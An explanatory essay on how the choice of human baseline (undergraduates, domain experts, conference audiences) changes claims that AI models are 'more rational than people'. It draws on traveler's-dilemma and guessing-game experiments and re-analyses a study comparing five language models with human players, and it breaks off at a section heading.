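# Choosing human baselines for evaluating AI behaviour: undergraduates, domain experts and conference audiences compared

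## What a human baseline is, and what "more rational than people" can mean

A human baseline is the measured behaviour of a group of people, which researchers compare with the behaviour of an AI system. They use it to interpret the system's score as, for example, "human-level" or "more rational than people", and the interpretation depends on which people they tested. Suppose an AI system makes 100 economic decisions, and 62 of them match what theory prescribes. First-year students who face the same decisions average 50 matches, and economists at a conference average 75. With accurate data in either case, researchers could report that the system is more rational than people if they tested only the students, or less rational if they tested only the economists.

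A human baseline means little unless the people do the same thing as the machine. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, ask for a large sample of people to work on the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. They propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and they would report the percentage of that sample that the AI system outperforms. Neither group in the invented case would qualify. The percentage would also be more informative than the averages, since a system that scores 62 might outperform nearly every student or little more than half. Practice is looser than this. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and judged the usual methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough.

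A subject pool is the population from which researchers recruit an experiment's participants, such as the first-year students of one university. A convenience sample is a group of participants chosen because they were easy to recruit. Croson (2005) noted that experimenters in both economics and psychology use "convenient populations (like undergraduate students)". In AI research, convenience samples tend to consist of graduate students, collaborators or online crowd workers, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026).

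A convenience sample causes problems only when there is sample mismatch, a difference between the people researchers measured and the people they draw conclusions about. How serious the problem is depends on the claim. *Testing the Waters* (Snowberg and Yariv, 2021) compared students with a representative US sample and with online workers. Correlations between behaviours were similar across the groups, while the students' behaviour marked a bound for that of the others. Snowberg told the American Economic Association that the choice of group does matter for finding the exact discount rate, the rate at which people mark down money they will receive later. *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations* (Fréchette, 2014), which reviews studies of subjects from rats to chief executives, similarly concluded that most effects have the same direction across pools and that almost all the differences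 are in size. An economist who wants to know whether a larger penalty makes people more cautious can therefore worry less about the choice of pool. The choice matters more for "more rational than people", because that is a claim about levels, which differ between pools.

### Undergraduates, domain experts and conference audiences

Undergraduates are the standard subjects in experimental economics. Researchers recruit them on campus and pay them a small fee for turning up, plus whatever they win. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, ran such sessions in Barcelona, and students in the early ones earned an average of about $8 for an hour. They admitted only first-years with no formal training in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, because lecturers use the game being studied as a teaching device and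 older students might already have seen it. The typical undergraduate in these studies is therefore bright but new to the subject, often because researchers chose students without training.

Experiments with students are easy to repeat as well as cheap, and Fréchette gives an example of what repetition can reveal. In the gift-exchange game, one player acts as a manager and another as an employee, and earlier experiments had found a good deal of mutual generosity. When a later team added a simple table of payoffs to the instructions, much of the generosity disappeared, apparently because some of the earlier players had misunderstood what their choices would do.

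Domain experts, or professionals, do the kind of task under study for a living. They are the obvious people to test when a theory is about them, such as traders for a theory of financial markets. But their time costs more, and access to them often depends on whom the researcher knows. Fréchette uses this to explain why so many studies test sports-card dealers, fruit pickers, tree planters and footballers. Professionals can also apply habits from their work to an abstract game where those habits are not appropriate.

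A conference audience consists of people at an academic meeting, here mostly on economics, game theory or decision-making, who play a game there. Researchers can recruit them with an announcement to the room, so they are also a convenience sample, though an unusually educated one. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) collected results from 17 runs of the guessing game, in which the number closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. Three runs used a total of 92 economists and game theorists, who played in or before seminars or by e-mail. Some had five minutes and others a week, whereas the undergraduates at Bonn and Caltech had about five minutes. Researchers use such groups to see how people who know the theory behave. But an economist who knows auction theory does not necessarily have a trader's experience of bidding.

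In a game, the participant pool also supplies the opponents. A game theorist in a seminar room knows the other players are game theorists too, so changing the pool changes which choice is sensible as well as who makes it.

### Yardsticks of rationality

To claim that an AI is "more rational than people", we need to specify a standard of rationality as well as a group of people. Economists most often use the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. For example, if two drivers meet on a road and both keep to the right, neither gains by moving to the left alone. Both keeping to the left would also be an equilibrium, so this standard does not always give a single answer.

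A weakly dominant choice is never worse than any other, whatever the other players do, and is sometimes better. For example, if three friends vote on whether to eat pizza or soup, the one who prefers pizza never does worse by voting for it, and does better whenever the other two split. She doesn't need to guess how they will vote. Failing to make a weakly dominant choice is therefore stronger evidence of a mistake than departing from equilibrium, at least if the experimenter has understood what the player wants.

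A best reply is the choice that does best against what the other players actually do. Against someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, the best reply is paper. The equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three signs at random with equal probability, which only breaks even on average against the rock player.

Consistency between choices can be tested without an opponent. If someone picks an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum and then a plum over the apple, no ranking of the three fruits fits their choices. Economists usually run the test with budgets and changing prices. It measures coherence rather than cleverness. The choices of rats, pigeons and monkeys are broadly consistent in this sense, Fréchette reports, while young children choose inconsistently more often than adults.

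Expected profit is the average gain from a choice, with each possible result weighted by its probability. A ticket that costs $4 and has an even chance of paying $10 or nothing has an expected profit of 0.5 × $10 − $4 = $1. A person who turns down every such ticket gives up $1 of expected profit each time, but their choices are consistent and show only a dislike of risk. An AI system that buys them all would have a higher expected profit than this person but would be no more consistent.

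### When equilibrium play loses

The gap between these yardsticks can be very wide. Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* describes a game that the economist Kaushik Basu devised in 1994 to show this. An airline has damaged two identical antiques. Each owner, without consulting the other, writes down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, the airline pays both owners that amount. If they differ, the airline pays both the lower amount, plus $2 for the owner who wrote it and minus $2 for the other.

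Suppose both players intend to write 100. Either could collect $101 by writing 99 instead. The other can see this too, so 98 then looks better than 99, and the undercutting continues down to 2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to write 2 and receive $2 each. If the rules allowed only the numbers 2 and 3, writing 2 would be dominant, because it earns more than writing 3 whatever the other player does ($4 against $3, or $2 against nothing). With 99 numbers allowed, 2 is still the equilibrium but is no longer dominant, because some higher choice does better against any number from 4 upwards.

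*Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma* (Becker, Carter and Naeve, 2005) reports an experiment with members of the Game Theory Society, nearly all of them professional game theorists. Each of 51 entrants submitted a strategy for use against the other 50 and stated what they expected the others to do on average. The experimenters would draw one entrant at random and pay $20 times that entrant's average result. Of the 45 entrants who named a single number, three chose 2, ten chose 100, and 23 chose something from 95 to 99. The entrant drawn had averaged 85 and received $1,700.

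Each of the three entrants who chose 2 earned $4 against anyone who wrote more and $2 against another 2. Each one's 50 opponents included the two others who wrote 2, so the average could not exceed $3.92, and the draw would have paid about $78. An entrant who wrote 97 earned at least $93 against every opponent who wrote 95 or more. An AI system that always writes 2 is more rational than 42 of these 45 game theorists if the standard is equilibrium play, but it ranks near the bottom if the standard is expected profit against the same people.

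Very few of the entrants expected their colleagues to play the equilibrium, and they were right. Grosskopf and Nagel point out that equilibrium strategies are usually not best replies to people who are not playing the equilibrium. Nagel and colleagues suggest that an equilibrium choice, though it looks highly rational, may come from a naive belief that everybody else is rational.

This defence does not apply to the ten who wrote 100. Writing 99 never pays less than writing 100, and it pays more if the opponent writes 99 or 100. Basu guesses that many people do not like to let a fellow traveller down for one more dollar. If he is right, those ten wanted something besides money, and judging them by the dollars they earned counts their preference as an error.

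Basu's article also describes results from other pools. The economist Ariel Rubinstein put a version of the game on the web for people who were about to attend one of his lectures on game theory, with numbers from 180 to 300 and no real payment. Of the roughly 2,500 who replied, fewer than one in seven chose the equilibrium and 55 per cent chose the maximum. Among the game theorists who named a single number, one in fifteen chose the equilibrium, so expertise does not seem to have made that choice more likely, though the prizes and ranges differ too much for a finer comparison. Economics students at the University of Virginia, playing for real money between 80 and 200 cents, chose 180 on average when the bonus was 5 cents and 120 when it was 80 cents. The equilibrium was 80 in both cases. A model that always answered 150 would have been nearer the equilibrium than the students when the bonus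 was 5 cents and further from it when the bonus was 80 cents, even though the pool was the same.

### Three questions that call for different baselines

Much of the confusion over baselines comes from conflating questions that need different baselines. If researchers want to know whether an AI system can stand in for people in experiments, the right baseline is the population they would otherwise have recruited. The aim is for the system to resemble that population, mistakes included, so performing better than people counts as failure.

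Resemblance is also hard to measure. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, discusses a test that measures how probable a model's answers are under the distribution of human answers. On average across several games, the model's answers were more probable than those of a randomly chosen human. Liang warns that a model could get the top score by always giving the most common human answer. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose A and 40 per cent choose B. A model that always says A scores 0.60, while a random person scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. The model scores higher even though it never gives the answer that 40 per cent of people choose. In the study Liang describes, the models' answers did vary far less than people's.

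In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026), an independent researcher, lists 15 studies of language models in strategic games and notes where each one's human figures came from. One used 88,595 people from an online platform, at least nine took their figures from earlier publications, and two had no human participants. Teo finds that the models are mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than "humans", but the people this word refers to differ from study to study.

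Another question is whether an AI system decides better than the people it would advise or replace, and the baseline for that has to be those people. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, uses 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks. The organisers paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two researchers then attempted each task, with the same computing budget and time limit as the AI and the same AI model to write their code, and the best human attempt became the baseline. This sets a high bar, because if two experts score 60 and 80, an AI system that scores 75 beats their average but still falls short of the baseline. The bar may be too low in one respect, since the researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, and a working scientist in 2026 may well use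 it for both.

Testing a model against a theoretical standard of rationality requires no human group. Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *STEER*, defined 64 "elements of rationality", each with some notion of a right answer, and tested 14 language models on multiple-choice questions about 49 of them. Where theory leaves room for dispute, the question can ask for the equilibrium strategy. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of those now outdated models, did very well on the easier material but no better than chance on questions about best replies and anything harder. Raman and colleagues let users decide whether to reward a model for being rational or for behaving like a human, including human biases. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for AI companies' model reports, companies can omit a human comparison if they explain why it would be infeasible or uninformative.

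Many studies of AI rationality compare how closely models and people meet a theoretical standard. In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), one measure counts a model as more rational than the human subjects if it gives strictly more Nash equilibrium answers than they do. The threshold therefore depends on the subject pool, and a pool with more equilibrium players could reverse the result even if the model's answers stayed the same. The measure also ignores winnings. In the traveler's dilemma, where the equilibrium answer is 2, a player who always chose 2 against members of the Game Theory Society would count as more rational than them, however little that player won.

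## How students, newspaper readers and game theorists play the guessing game

In the guessing game, as in the traveler's dilemma, the equilibrium choice usually loses. Researchers have tried the guessing game on many more kinds of people. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100 without knowing what the others will pick. The target is a fixed fraction of the average, usually two-thirds. Whoever is closest to the target wins a prize, and the others get nothing. If five people pick 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the average is 30, two-thirds of it is 20, and the person who picked 20 wins.

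The game's other name, the beauty contest, comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes. In 1936 he compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition, who pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs and win by coming closest to the average preference. Each entrant therefore tries to pick the faces that the others will pick. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, pointed out that Keynes's contest corresponds to a guessing game with a fraction of one, where the target is the average itself. Any number that all the players choose is then an equilibrium, so researchers can learn little from their choices about how far ahead they think. With a fraction of two-thirds, each further step of thought leads to a lower number.

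### Why the equilibrium is zero, and where people stop

The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.67. A guess of 66.67 is therefore never worse than a higher one and sometimes better. A player who expects everyone else to see this can also rule out numbers above two-thirds of 66.67, or 44.44. If the player expects the others to take this second step too, the limit drops to 29.63, then to 19.75, and so on. After n rounds of this reasoning the limit is 100 × (2/3)ⁿ, which falls below 1 at the twelfth round and approaches zero, the only guess that is never ruled out.

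A shorter proof shows that zero is the only Nash equilibrium. If any player chooses a positive number, the target lies below the highest number chosen, so whoever chose that number would have a better chance with a lower one. Everyone choosing zero is the only outcome in which no player has a reason to change.

The first round of elimination requires no belief about the other players. The second requires the belief that they have completed the first, and each later round adds another layer of beliefs about beliefs. By the twelfth, a player needs beliefs that few people would hold about a room of strangers. Mauersberger, Nagel and Bühren (2019) observe in *Bounded rationality in Keynesian beauty contests* that rationality alone rules out only the numbers above 66.67.

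Nagel proposed that real players reason a few steps ahead and then stop, which is now known as level-k reasoning. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is about 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and chooses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and chooses two-thirds of 33.3, or 22.2. Level 3 gives 14.8 and level 4 gives 9.9. These figures ignore the small effect of a player's own number on the average. If the other 15 players in a group of 16 average 50, the exact best reply is 32.6, but Nagel saw no sign that anyone made this correction.

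Level-k reasoning resembles repeated elimination but starts from 50 instead of 100, so researchers can test the two accounts against each other. With a fraction of two-thirds, guesses should cluster around 33, 22 and 15 if people start from 50, and around 67, 44 and 30 if they start from 100. With a fraction of one-half, guesses at 25 and 12.5 would fit either account because both sequences include those numbers. Nagel used two-thirds to tell the accounts apart, and ran other sessions with one-half because it makes the calculations easier.

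### Students in the laboratory

Between 15 and 18 students took part in each of Nagel's sessions. They sat far apart in a large classroom and could not talk. The winner of each round received 20 German marks, about $13 at the time, and everyone received 5 marks for turning up. In the first round, the average guess was 27.05 among the 48 students who played with a fraction of one-half and 36.73 among the 67 who played with two-thirds. Nobody in either group chose zero, and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10.

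Almost half of the guesses were close to level 1 or level 2, and few fell between the two. At most a tenth were at level 3 or higher. A starting point of 50 fitted the guesses better than one of 100.

None of these students made the equilibrium guess of zero, but they did much better when judged by how close they came to the best reply to the others' guesses. The winning target was about 13.5 across the one-half sessions and 24.5 across the two-thirds sessions, both close to level 2. Between a quarter and a third of the students guessed in that region, and Nagel concluded that many of them were playing approximately optimally given what the others did. A game theorist who guessed zero in a two-thirds session would probably have lost to most of the students, since zero was as far from a target of 24.5 as 49 was.

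### From the laboratory to the newspapers

Nagel and colleagues compared 17 experiments, including three 1997 newspaper contests with about 7,900 entries in total. Richard Thaler ran one in the *Financial Times*, and Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Nagel independently ran another in *Expansión*, a Spanish business daily. Reinhard Selten and Nagel then ran a third in *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*, the German edition of *Scientific American*. The average guesses were 18.91 in the *Financial Times*, 25.47 in *Expansión* and 22.08 in *Spektrum*.

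The *Financial Times* readers seemed to reason furthest, but their instructions included a worked example in which 20 was the winning number, and guesses above 50 were much rarer there than in the other two contests. When Nagel and colleagues excluded all guesses above 50, the difference between *Financial Times* and *Spektrum* readers was no longer statistically significant. The *Financial Times*'s lawyer had also insisted on whole numbers and a written explanation from each entrant, fearing that the contest would otherwise count as gambling. The explanations may have made little difference, since in *Expansión*, where comments were voluntary, entries with a comment averaged 25.2 and those without averaged 25.5.

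The groups differed most in how often they chose the equilibrium. None of the Bonn students chose it, compared with about 7 per cent of economics students in Barcelona who took the question home for a week and 13 per cent of newspaper readers. In the four runs that Nagel and colleagues classed as involving game theorists, between 20 and 40 per cent chose it.

To compare the other guesses, they fitted a statistical model that treats each group as a mixture of people who guess at random and people whose guesses cluster around particular numbers. They fixed the cluster near zero in advance and estimated the positions of the others from the data. When they required the same clusters for all groups, the centres were 33.5, 22.6 and 13.5, close to the theoretical values of 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. The table gives the estimated percentage of each group at each level, along with the average guesses that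 Mauersberger and colleagues report.

| Group and thinking time | People | Average guess | Random | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | At or near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn and Caltech students, 5 minutes | 86 | 35.13 | 34 | 38 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Barcelona students in class, 5 minutes | 138 | 28.54 | 31 | 20 | 27 | 9 | 14 |
| Barcelona students at home, 1 week | 119 | 25.20 | 23 | 22 | 12 | 36 | 7 |
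| Internet newsgroup, 1 week | 150 | 22.16 | 25 | 12 | 19 | 13 | 30 |
| Newspaper readers, 1 to 2 weeks | 7,889 | 23.08 | 27 | 11 | 23 | 12 | 27 |
| Game theorists and others, 5 minutes to 3 weeks | 146 | 17.15 | 11 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 55 |

People in all the groups use similar steps of reasoning, but the number who stop at each step varies between groups, which fits the general pattern in Fréchette's review. Because of these differences, Nagel and colleagues wrote that experimenters should "apply with caution the results of their experiments to the wider world".

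The warning also applies to the group labels. Mauersberger and colleagues list the 146 people in the last row as economists. According to the 1999 working paper, 54 of them were third- and fourth-year undergraduates in a game theory class at Bonn, who had three weeks to answer. The other 92 included graduate students as well as academics. If an AI study uses 17.15 as the average for "economists", more than a third of the people in its baseline were undergraduates.

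These 54 students also show that knowing participants are undergraduates is little help in predicting their guesses. The median guess in their run was close to zero, as it was in one of the runs with economists, but no student chose zero in Nagel's original sessions at the same university. The obvious explanation is their course in game theory, although having three weeks to think may have contributed.

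The category "newspaper readers" is no more precise. Gong, of Rutgers University, cites two later contests, one in the Danish newspaper *Politiken* with 19,196 entries and one in *The New York Times* with 56,000. The winning guesses were 21.6 and 19, which imply averages of about 32 and 28.5. The Danish readers' average was much closer to that of Nagel's students than to that of the *Financial Times* readers.

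### What else differed between the groups

The groups played under very different conditions, so the table is not a reliable ranking by education or intelligence. Nagel and colleagues suggest that thinking time matters, because equilibrium choices were more common among the Barcelona students who took the question home than among the Bonn students who had five minutes. The two Barcelona groups are easier to compare, since both were second-year economics students who knew little game theory. Their estimated share at or near zero fell from 14 per cent with five minutes to 7 per cent with a week, while the share at level 3 rose from 9 to 36 per cent. If the extra time had any effect, it seems to have moved people towards about 15, the level 3 choice, more than towards zero. About 15 was probably the better choice, since two-thirds of the take-home group's average was 16.8.

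The prizes ranged from about $13 in Nagel's sessions to roughly $600 in *Spektrum*, $800 in *Expansión*, and two return business-class tickets to New York or Chicago in the *Financial Times*. The newspaper entrants had also selected themselves. Students who sign up for a laboratory session agree to do whatever the experimenter has planned, but newspaper readers saw the puzzle before deciding whether to enter, so the average excludes those who found it dull or baffling.

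Talking to others probably mattered too. Newspaper readers, unlike the Bonn students, could confer before guessing. Of the *Spektrum* entrants, 21 said they had first tried the game on friends, relatives or school classes. Half of these guessed between 12 and 17, the range that contained the winning number in all three contests, compared with 14 per cent of all entrants. One entrant ran the newsgroup experiment shown in the table. He collected 150 replies, found a winning number of 14.81, submitted 14.2 to *Spektrum* and narrowly lost to a guess of 14.7. He played excellently but used hardly any of the reasoning that the game is supposed to measure. A school class in Göttingen reasoned its way towards the equilibrium over two lessons and submitted 0.0228623.

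Practice can close the gap between students and experts. Nagel's students played four rounds, and after each one the experimenter wrote all the guesses and the target on the blackboard. By the last round, the averages in the four two-thirds sessions had fallen to between 3.2 and 16.7, all below the 17.15 of the group labelled economists, who were guessing for the first time. The students did not seem to be thinking further ahead than before. Their most common choice was still about two steps down from the previous round's average, but they started from a lower number because they had seen the last result. A baseline from the fourth round would therefore make the same students look far more "rational" than one from the first.

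### Why a lower number is not simply a more rational one

*Spektrum* readers sent comments with their entries, and Nagel and colleagues drew a random sample of 50 from those who had described the whole chain of reasoning down to the equilibrium of zero. Only 21 of the 50 chose a number from 0 to 1. The other 29 deliberately chose higher numbers because they did not expect everyone else to reason that far.

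The 29 were right, though most did not guess high enough. The winning number was 14.7, but the average guess in the sample was 6, and 40 of the 50 guessed below 10. Someone who took two steps and wrote 22 missed the target by about 7, less than the typical reader who had solved the game completely. The 21 with the lowest guesses missed by about 14. Only the closest entry wins, so they lost no money by being further away, but the distances show how well each reader predicted the others. Nagel and colleagues attribute the lowest guesses to what psychologists call false consensus, people's assumption that others reason as they do.

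A guess alone therefore doesn't show how far someone can reason. A guess of 22 may come from a person who can reason only two steps ahead, from one who has worked out the equilibrium but expects the others to stop at level 1, or from one who picked a lucky number. A low guess depends on both the player's ability to reason and their belief about the opponents, which can be wrong. A language model's guess is ambiguous in the same way, whichever group of people it is compared with.

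Nor is there a single best number to aim for. The target was 24.5 for Nagel's students, 15.4 for the newspaper readers taken together and 11.4 for the group labelled economists. A player who always guessed 15 would have been almost exactly right among the newspaper readers, too high among the economists and much too low among the students. Zero would have been too low in all three groups, even in the one where more than half the guesses were at or near it. (With only two players the lower number always wins, and this objection to zero disappears.)

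Guesses above 66.67 are the only ones a player can rule out without any belief about the other players. About 10 per cent of Nagel's students in the two-thirds sessions guessed that high. The rest passed this test of rationality, although none chose the equilibrium. Even a guess of 100 is not always a failure of reasoning. During the *Expansión* contest, one entrant e-mailed friends asking them to submit 100 and pass the request on, so that the average would rise and his own high guess could win.

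## Language models in the guessing game, compared with students and with conference audiences

A language model that guesses 25 in the two-thirds game guesses lower than Nagel's students, who averaged 36.73, but higher than the group labelled economists, who averaged 17.15. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) compared five models with students and conference audiences. They concluded that the models "systematically behave in a more sophisticated way" than the people in the original experiments, meaning the models' guesses were closer to the equilibrium of zero. The models guessed lower than students in every comparison for which they had a human average. But in the 18-player game, two of the five models guessed higher than the conference audience.

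### Five models and 16 scenarios

Alekseenko and colleagues took their 16 scenarios from five earlier papers on human players. Each scenario sets the number of players, the fraction, and the statistic it applies to (average, median or maximum). It also describes the opponents, for example as undergraduates or angry people. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since overtaken all five. Each model answered each scenario 50 times, each time in a new conversation, for a total of 4,000 answers. The opponents existed only in the prompt, so nobody averaged the guesses or picked a winner.

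The prompt contained the rules, a description of the opponents, and an instruction to choose a whole number from 0 to 100 and explain the choice. It also included a statement that the model belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same "skills, knowledge, level of intelligence, education". It mentioned no prize. Alekseenko and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the answers, since the original experiments offered various incentives.

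All 4,000 answers kept to the rules. GPT-4o then sorted the explanations by type of reasoning and found only 23 with no strategic content. In 487 of Llama's 800 explanations the reasoning ran all the way to zero, compared with 16 of Claude's. (GPT-4o was also one of the players, so it was partly classifying its own answers.)

In the scenario based on Nagel's two-thirds sessions, the models' average guesses ranged from 2.80 for Llama to 22.24 for GPT-4o mini, while her students averaged 36.73. With a fraction of one-half, the models' averages ranged from 2.00 to 20.42, and the students averaged 27.05. Nagel did not test a conference audience, so the comparison between students and conference audiences comes from two scenarios based on Grosskopf and Nagel's experiments, both with 18 players and a fraction of two-thirds. The table gives the average guesses, with the models' standard deviations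 in brackets.

| Player | Against first-year students | Against a conference audience |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 29.31 | 18.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.56 (2.49) | 15.34 (5.40) |
| GPT-4o | 26.10 (5.00) | 20.52 (4.51) |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.74 (4.72) | 21.58 (4.90) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.32 (2.90) | 7.38 (6.10) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.94 (10.20) | 0.72 (3.58) |

All five models guessed lower than the students. GPT-4o guessed 1.54 higher than the conference audience, and GPT-4o mini guessed 2.60 higher.

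It is not entirely clear who this audience was. Alekseenko and colleagues call it the audience of economics or psychology conferences on decision-making in their list of scenarios, but the audience of game theory conferences in their results. The difference could matter, because there is more reason to guess low against game theorists than against psychologists.

Alekseenko and colleagues also counted how often a model's average matched the human one. They had exact human averages for 30 comparisons, and called a pair a match if the two averages did not differ significantly at the 1 per cent level. Only two pairs matched, and the researchers concluded that the models do not play like people. GPT-4o, in the table above, and GPT-4o mini, in a two-player game, each matched a conference audience, but no model matched any group of students.

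Others who cite the study tend to leave out this exception. Teo's review of 15 studies lists the models as closer to equilibrium than humans. In a later paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), Teo puts the models at around 18 and "the human" at 37, the average for Nagel's students. The headline of PsyPost's *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* calls the models "hyper rational".

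### Changing the opponents and the player at once

When Alekseenko and colleagues moved from students to a conference audience, they changed the human baseline, the opponents the model expected, and the skills it was supposed to have. A model might guess lower against the audience because it predicts that experts will guess low, or because it is playing the part of an expert. The instruction to be like the opponents could also lower guesses, because players who think exactly alike will all choose the same number, and zero is the only number that equals two-thirds of itself. This may partly explain why Llama guessed so close to zero.

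The design is defensible for studying whether models can stand in for human participants. The people at the conferences also differed from the students in both their skill and the opponents they faced, and they already knew who they were, whereas a model needs that information in its prompt. The design is less suitable for judging the models' own sophistication, because it asks each model to imitate two groups with different abilities.

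The result depends on which group's average the models' guesses are compared with. When guessing against students, four of the five models were above the conference audience's average of 18.98, and only Llama, at 15.94, was below it. When guessing against the conference audience, all five were below the students' average, by between 8 and 29 points. A researcher could therefore use the same 500 answers to report that four of the five models are less sophisticated than people, or that all five are more sophisticated.

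The crossed comparison is also flawed. People at a game theory conference would probably guess higher if they knew they were playing first-year students rather than colleagues, so 18.98 may be too low a baseline for play against students. There is no measurement of how the conference audience would guess against first-years, so we cannot tell whether the models or the experts would reason further against the same opponents.

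Other researchers have varied only the opponents. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had the same people play the guessing game against other people and against two early language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The participants chose significantly lower numbers against the models. Their ability was the same in both games, so the difference must have come from what they expected of their opponents. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) makes a similar comparison with models as the players, using two prompts that differ only in whether the opponents are humans or other AI models. Neither prompt assigns the player particular skills, which removes the ambiguity in Alekseenko and colleagues' design.

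Descriptions of the opponents can greatly change a model's guesses. In another pair of scenarios, with 24 players, the opponents had either low or high scores on the cognitive reflection test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers. Gemini averaged 24.92 against the low scorers and 0.38 against the high scorers, while GPT-4o averaged 30.44 and 8.60. People with high scores also chose lower numbers in the original experiment, but those scores were the guessers' own, whereas the scores in the prompt applied to everyone in the game.

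### Ranking the models by distance from the winning number

If we again ignore the model's own guess, the winning number is about 19.5 for the students and 12.7 for the conference audience. The next table shows how far each average guess was from these numbers.

| Player | Distance from 19.5, against students | Distance from 12.7, against the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
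| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.6 | 11.9 |
| People in the original experiment | 9.8 | 6.3 |

Claude comes first against both groups. Llama, which was nearest to the equilibrium against the conference audience, is now last. In the scenario based on Nagel's two-thirds sessions, the winning number was about 24.5 and all five models guessed too low. The closer a model was to the equilibrium of zero, the further it was from winning, so the two measures rank the models in exactly opposite order.

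The choice of human group also matters when the measure is distance from the winning number. All five models' averages were closer to that number than the students' average was, but only Claude's and Gemini's were closer than the conference audience's.

An average can be close to the winning number even when individual guesses are far from it, because high and low guesses cancel out. Llama's average against students was only 3.6 from the winning number, but its typical answer missed by about 11 (root mean square), compared with about 3 for Claude. People's guesses vary even more. The mixture of guesses estimated for game theorists in the previous section implies a standard deviation of about 20, if the random guesses are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A typical member of the conference audience would then have missed by about 21, more than a typical answer from any of the five models. GPT-4o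 could therefore be a better player than most of the audience, even though its average was further from the winning number than theirs.

The models also differed in how much they adjusted to their opponents. The winning number is 6.9 lower with the conference audience than with the students. GPT-4o and Claude lowered their guesses by 5.6 and 5.2, close to that difference, while GPT-4o mini lowered its guess by only 2.2. Gemini and Llama lowered theirs by 15.9 and 15.2, more than twice the difference in the winning number. Alekseenko and colleagues checked only whether the guesses moved in the expected direction, and all five models passed all six of these checks.

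A check they did not make would have given the opposite result. Nagel's students and Grosskopf and Nagel's first-years played by the same rules in groups of similar size, and the first-years guessed about 7 points lower on average. A model that could predict both groups would therefore guess lower against the first-years, but all five models guessed higher. Gemini guessed 14.86 against "undergraduate students of various faculties" and 23.32 against first-year economics students, while Llama's guess rose from 2.80 to 15.94. The models probably guessed higher because "first-year" suggests inexperience, which is a sensible inference from the description but was wrong about these students.

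### Allowing for error in the human average

Alekseenko and colleagues tested each difference with a t-statistic, which is the difference divided by its standard error. The standard error measures how much the result would vary if they collected the data again, and a t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5 per cent level. For GPT-4o against the conference audience, they calculated

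t = 1.54 / (4.51 / √50) = 2.41.

This formula includes the variation in GPT-4o's 50 answers but treats the human average of 18.98 as exact. That average also comes from a limited number of people, and another audience would have produced a different one. A test that allows for both sources of error divides the difference by

√(s²/n + h²/m),

where s and n are the standard deviation and number of the model's answers, and h and m are the same figures for the people.

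Alekseenko and colleagues report neither h nor m, so suppose that each human average came from 50 people whose guesses had a standard deviation of 15. That standard deviation is probably too small, since the mixtures in the previous section imply about 20 for game theorists and 23 for Barcelona students with five minutes to think. A smaller standard deviation makes it easier to find a difference, so the assumption favours the original conclusion.

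| Model | Students: original t | Students: with human error | Audience: original t | Audience: with human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −24.83 | −4.07 | −4.77 | −1.61 |
| GPT-4o | −4.54 | −1.44 | 2.41 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | −8.35 | −2.50 | 3.75 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −14.59 | −2.77 | −13.44 | −5.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −9.27 | −5.21 | −36.06 | −8.37 |

Four of the five models still guess significantly lower than the students, but only Gemini and Llama guess significantly lower than the conference audience. The two results that seemed to show models guessing higher than experts are no longer significant, and neither is Claude's lower average. GPT-4o does not differ significantly from either group, but this is not evidence that it plays like both. The human averages are so uncertain that the test could easily miss a difference of several points.

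The result for GPT-4o does not depend much on the assumed number of people. With a standard deviation of 15, its difference of 1.54 from the conference audience would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only if the human average came from about 1,070 people or more. Even with an implausibly small standard deviation of 10, about 475 people would be needed.

The GPT-4o sample is also a problem, because all 50 answers came from the same prompt. More answers would make the average for that prompt more precise, but they would not show how GPT-4o plays when the game is worded differently.

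### Stones in a television show

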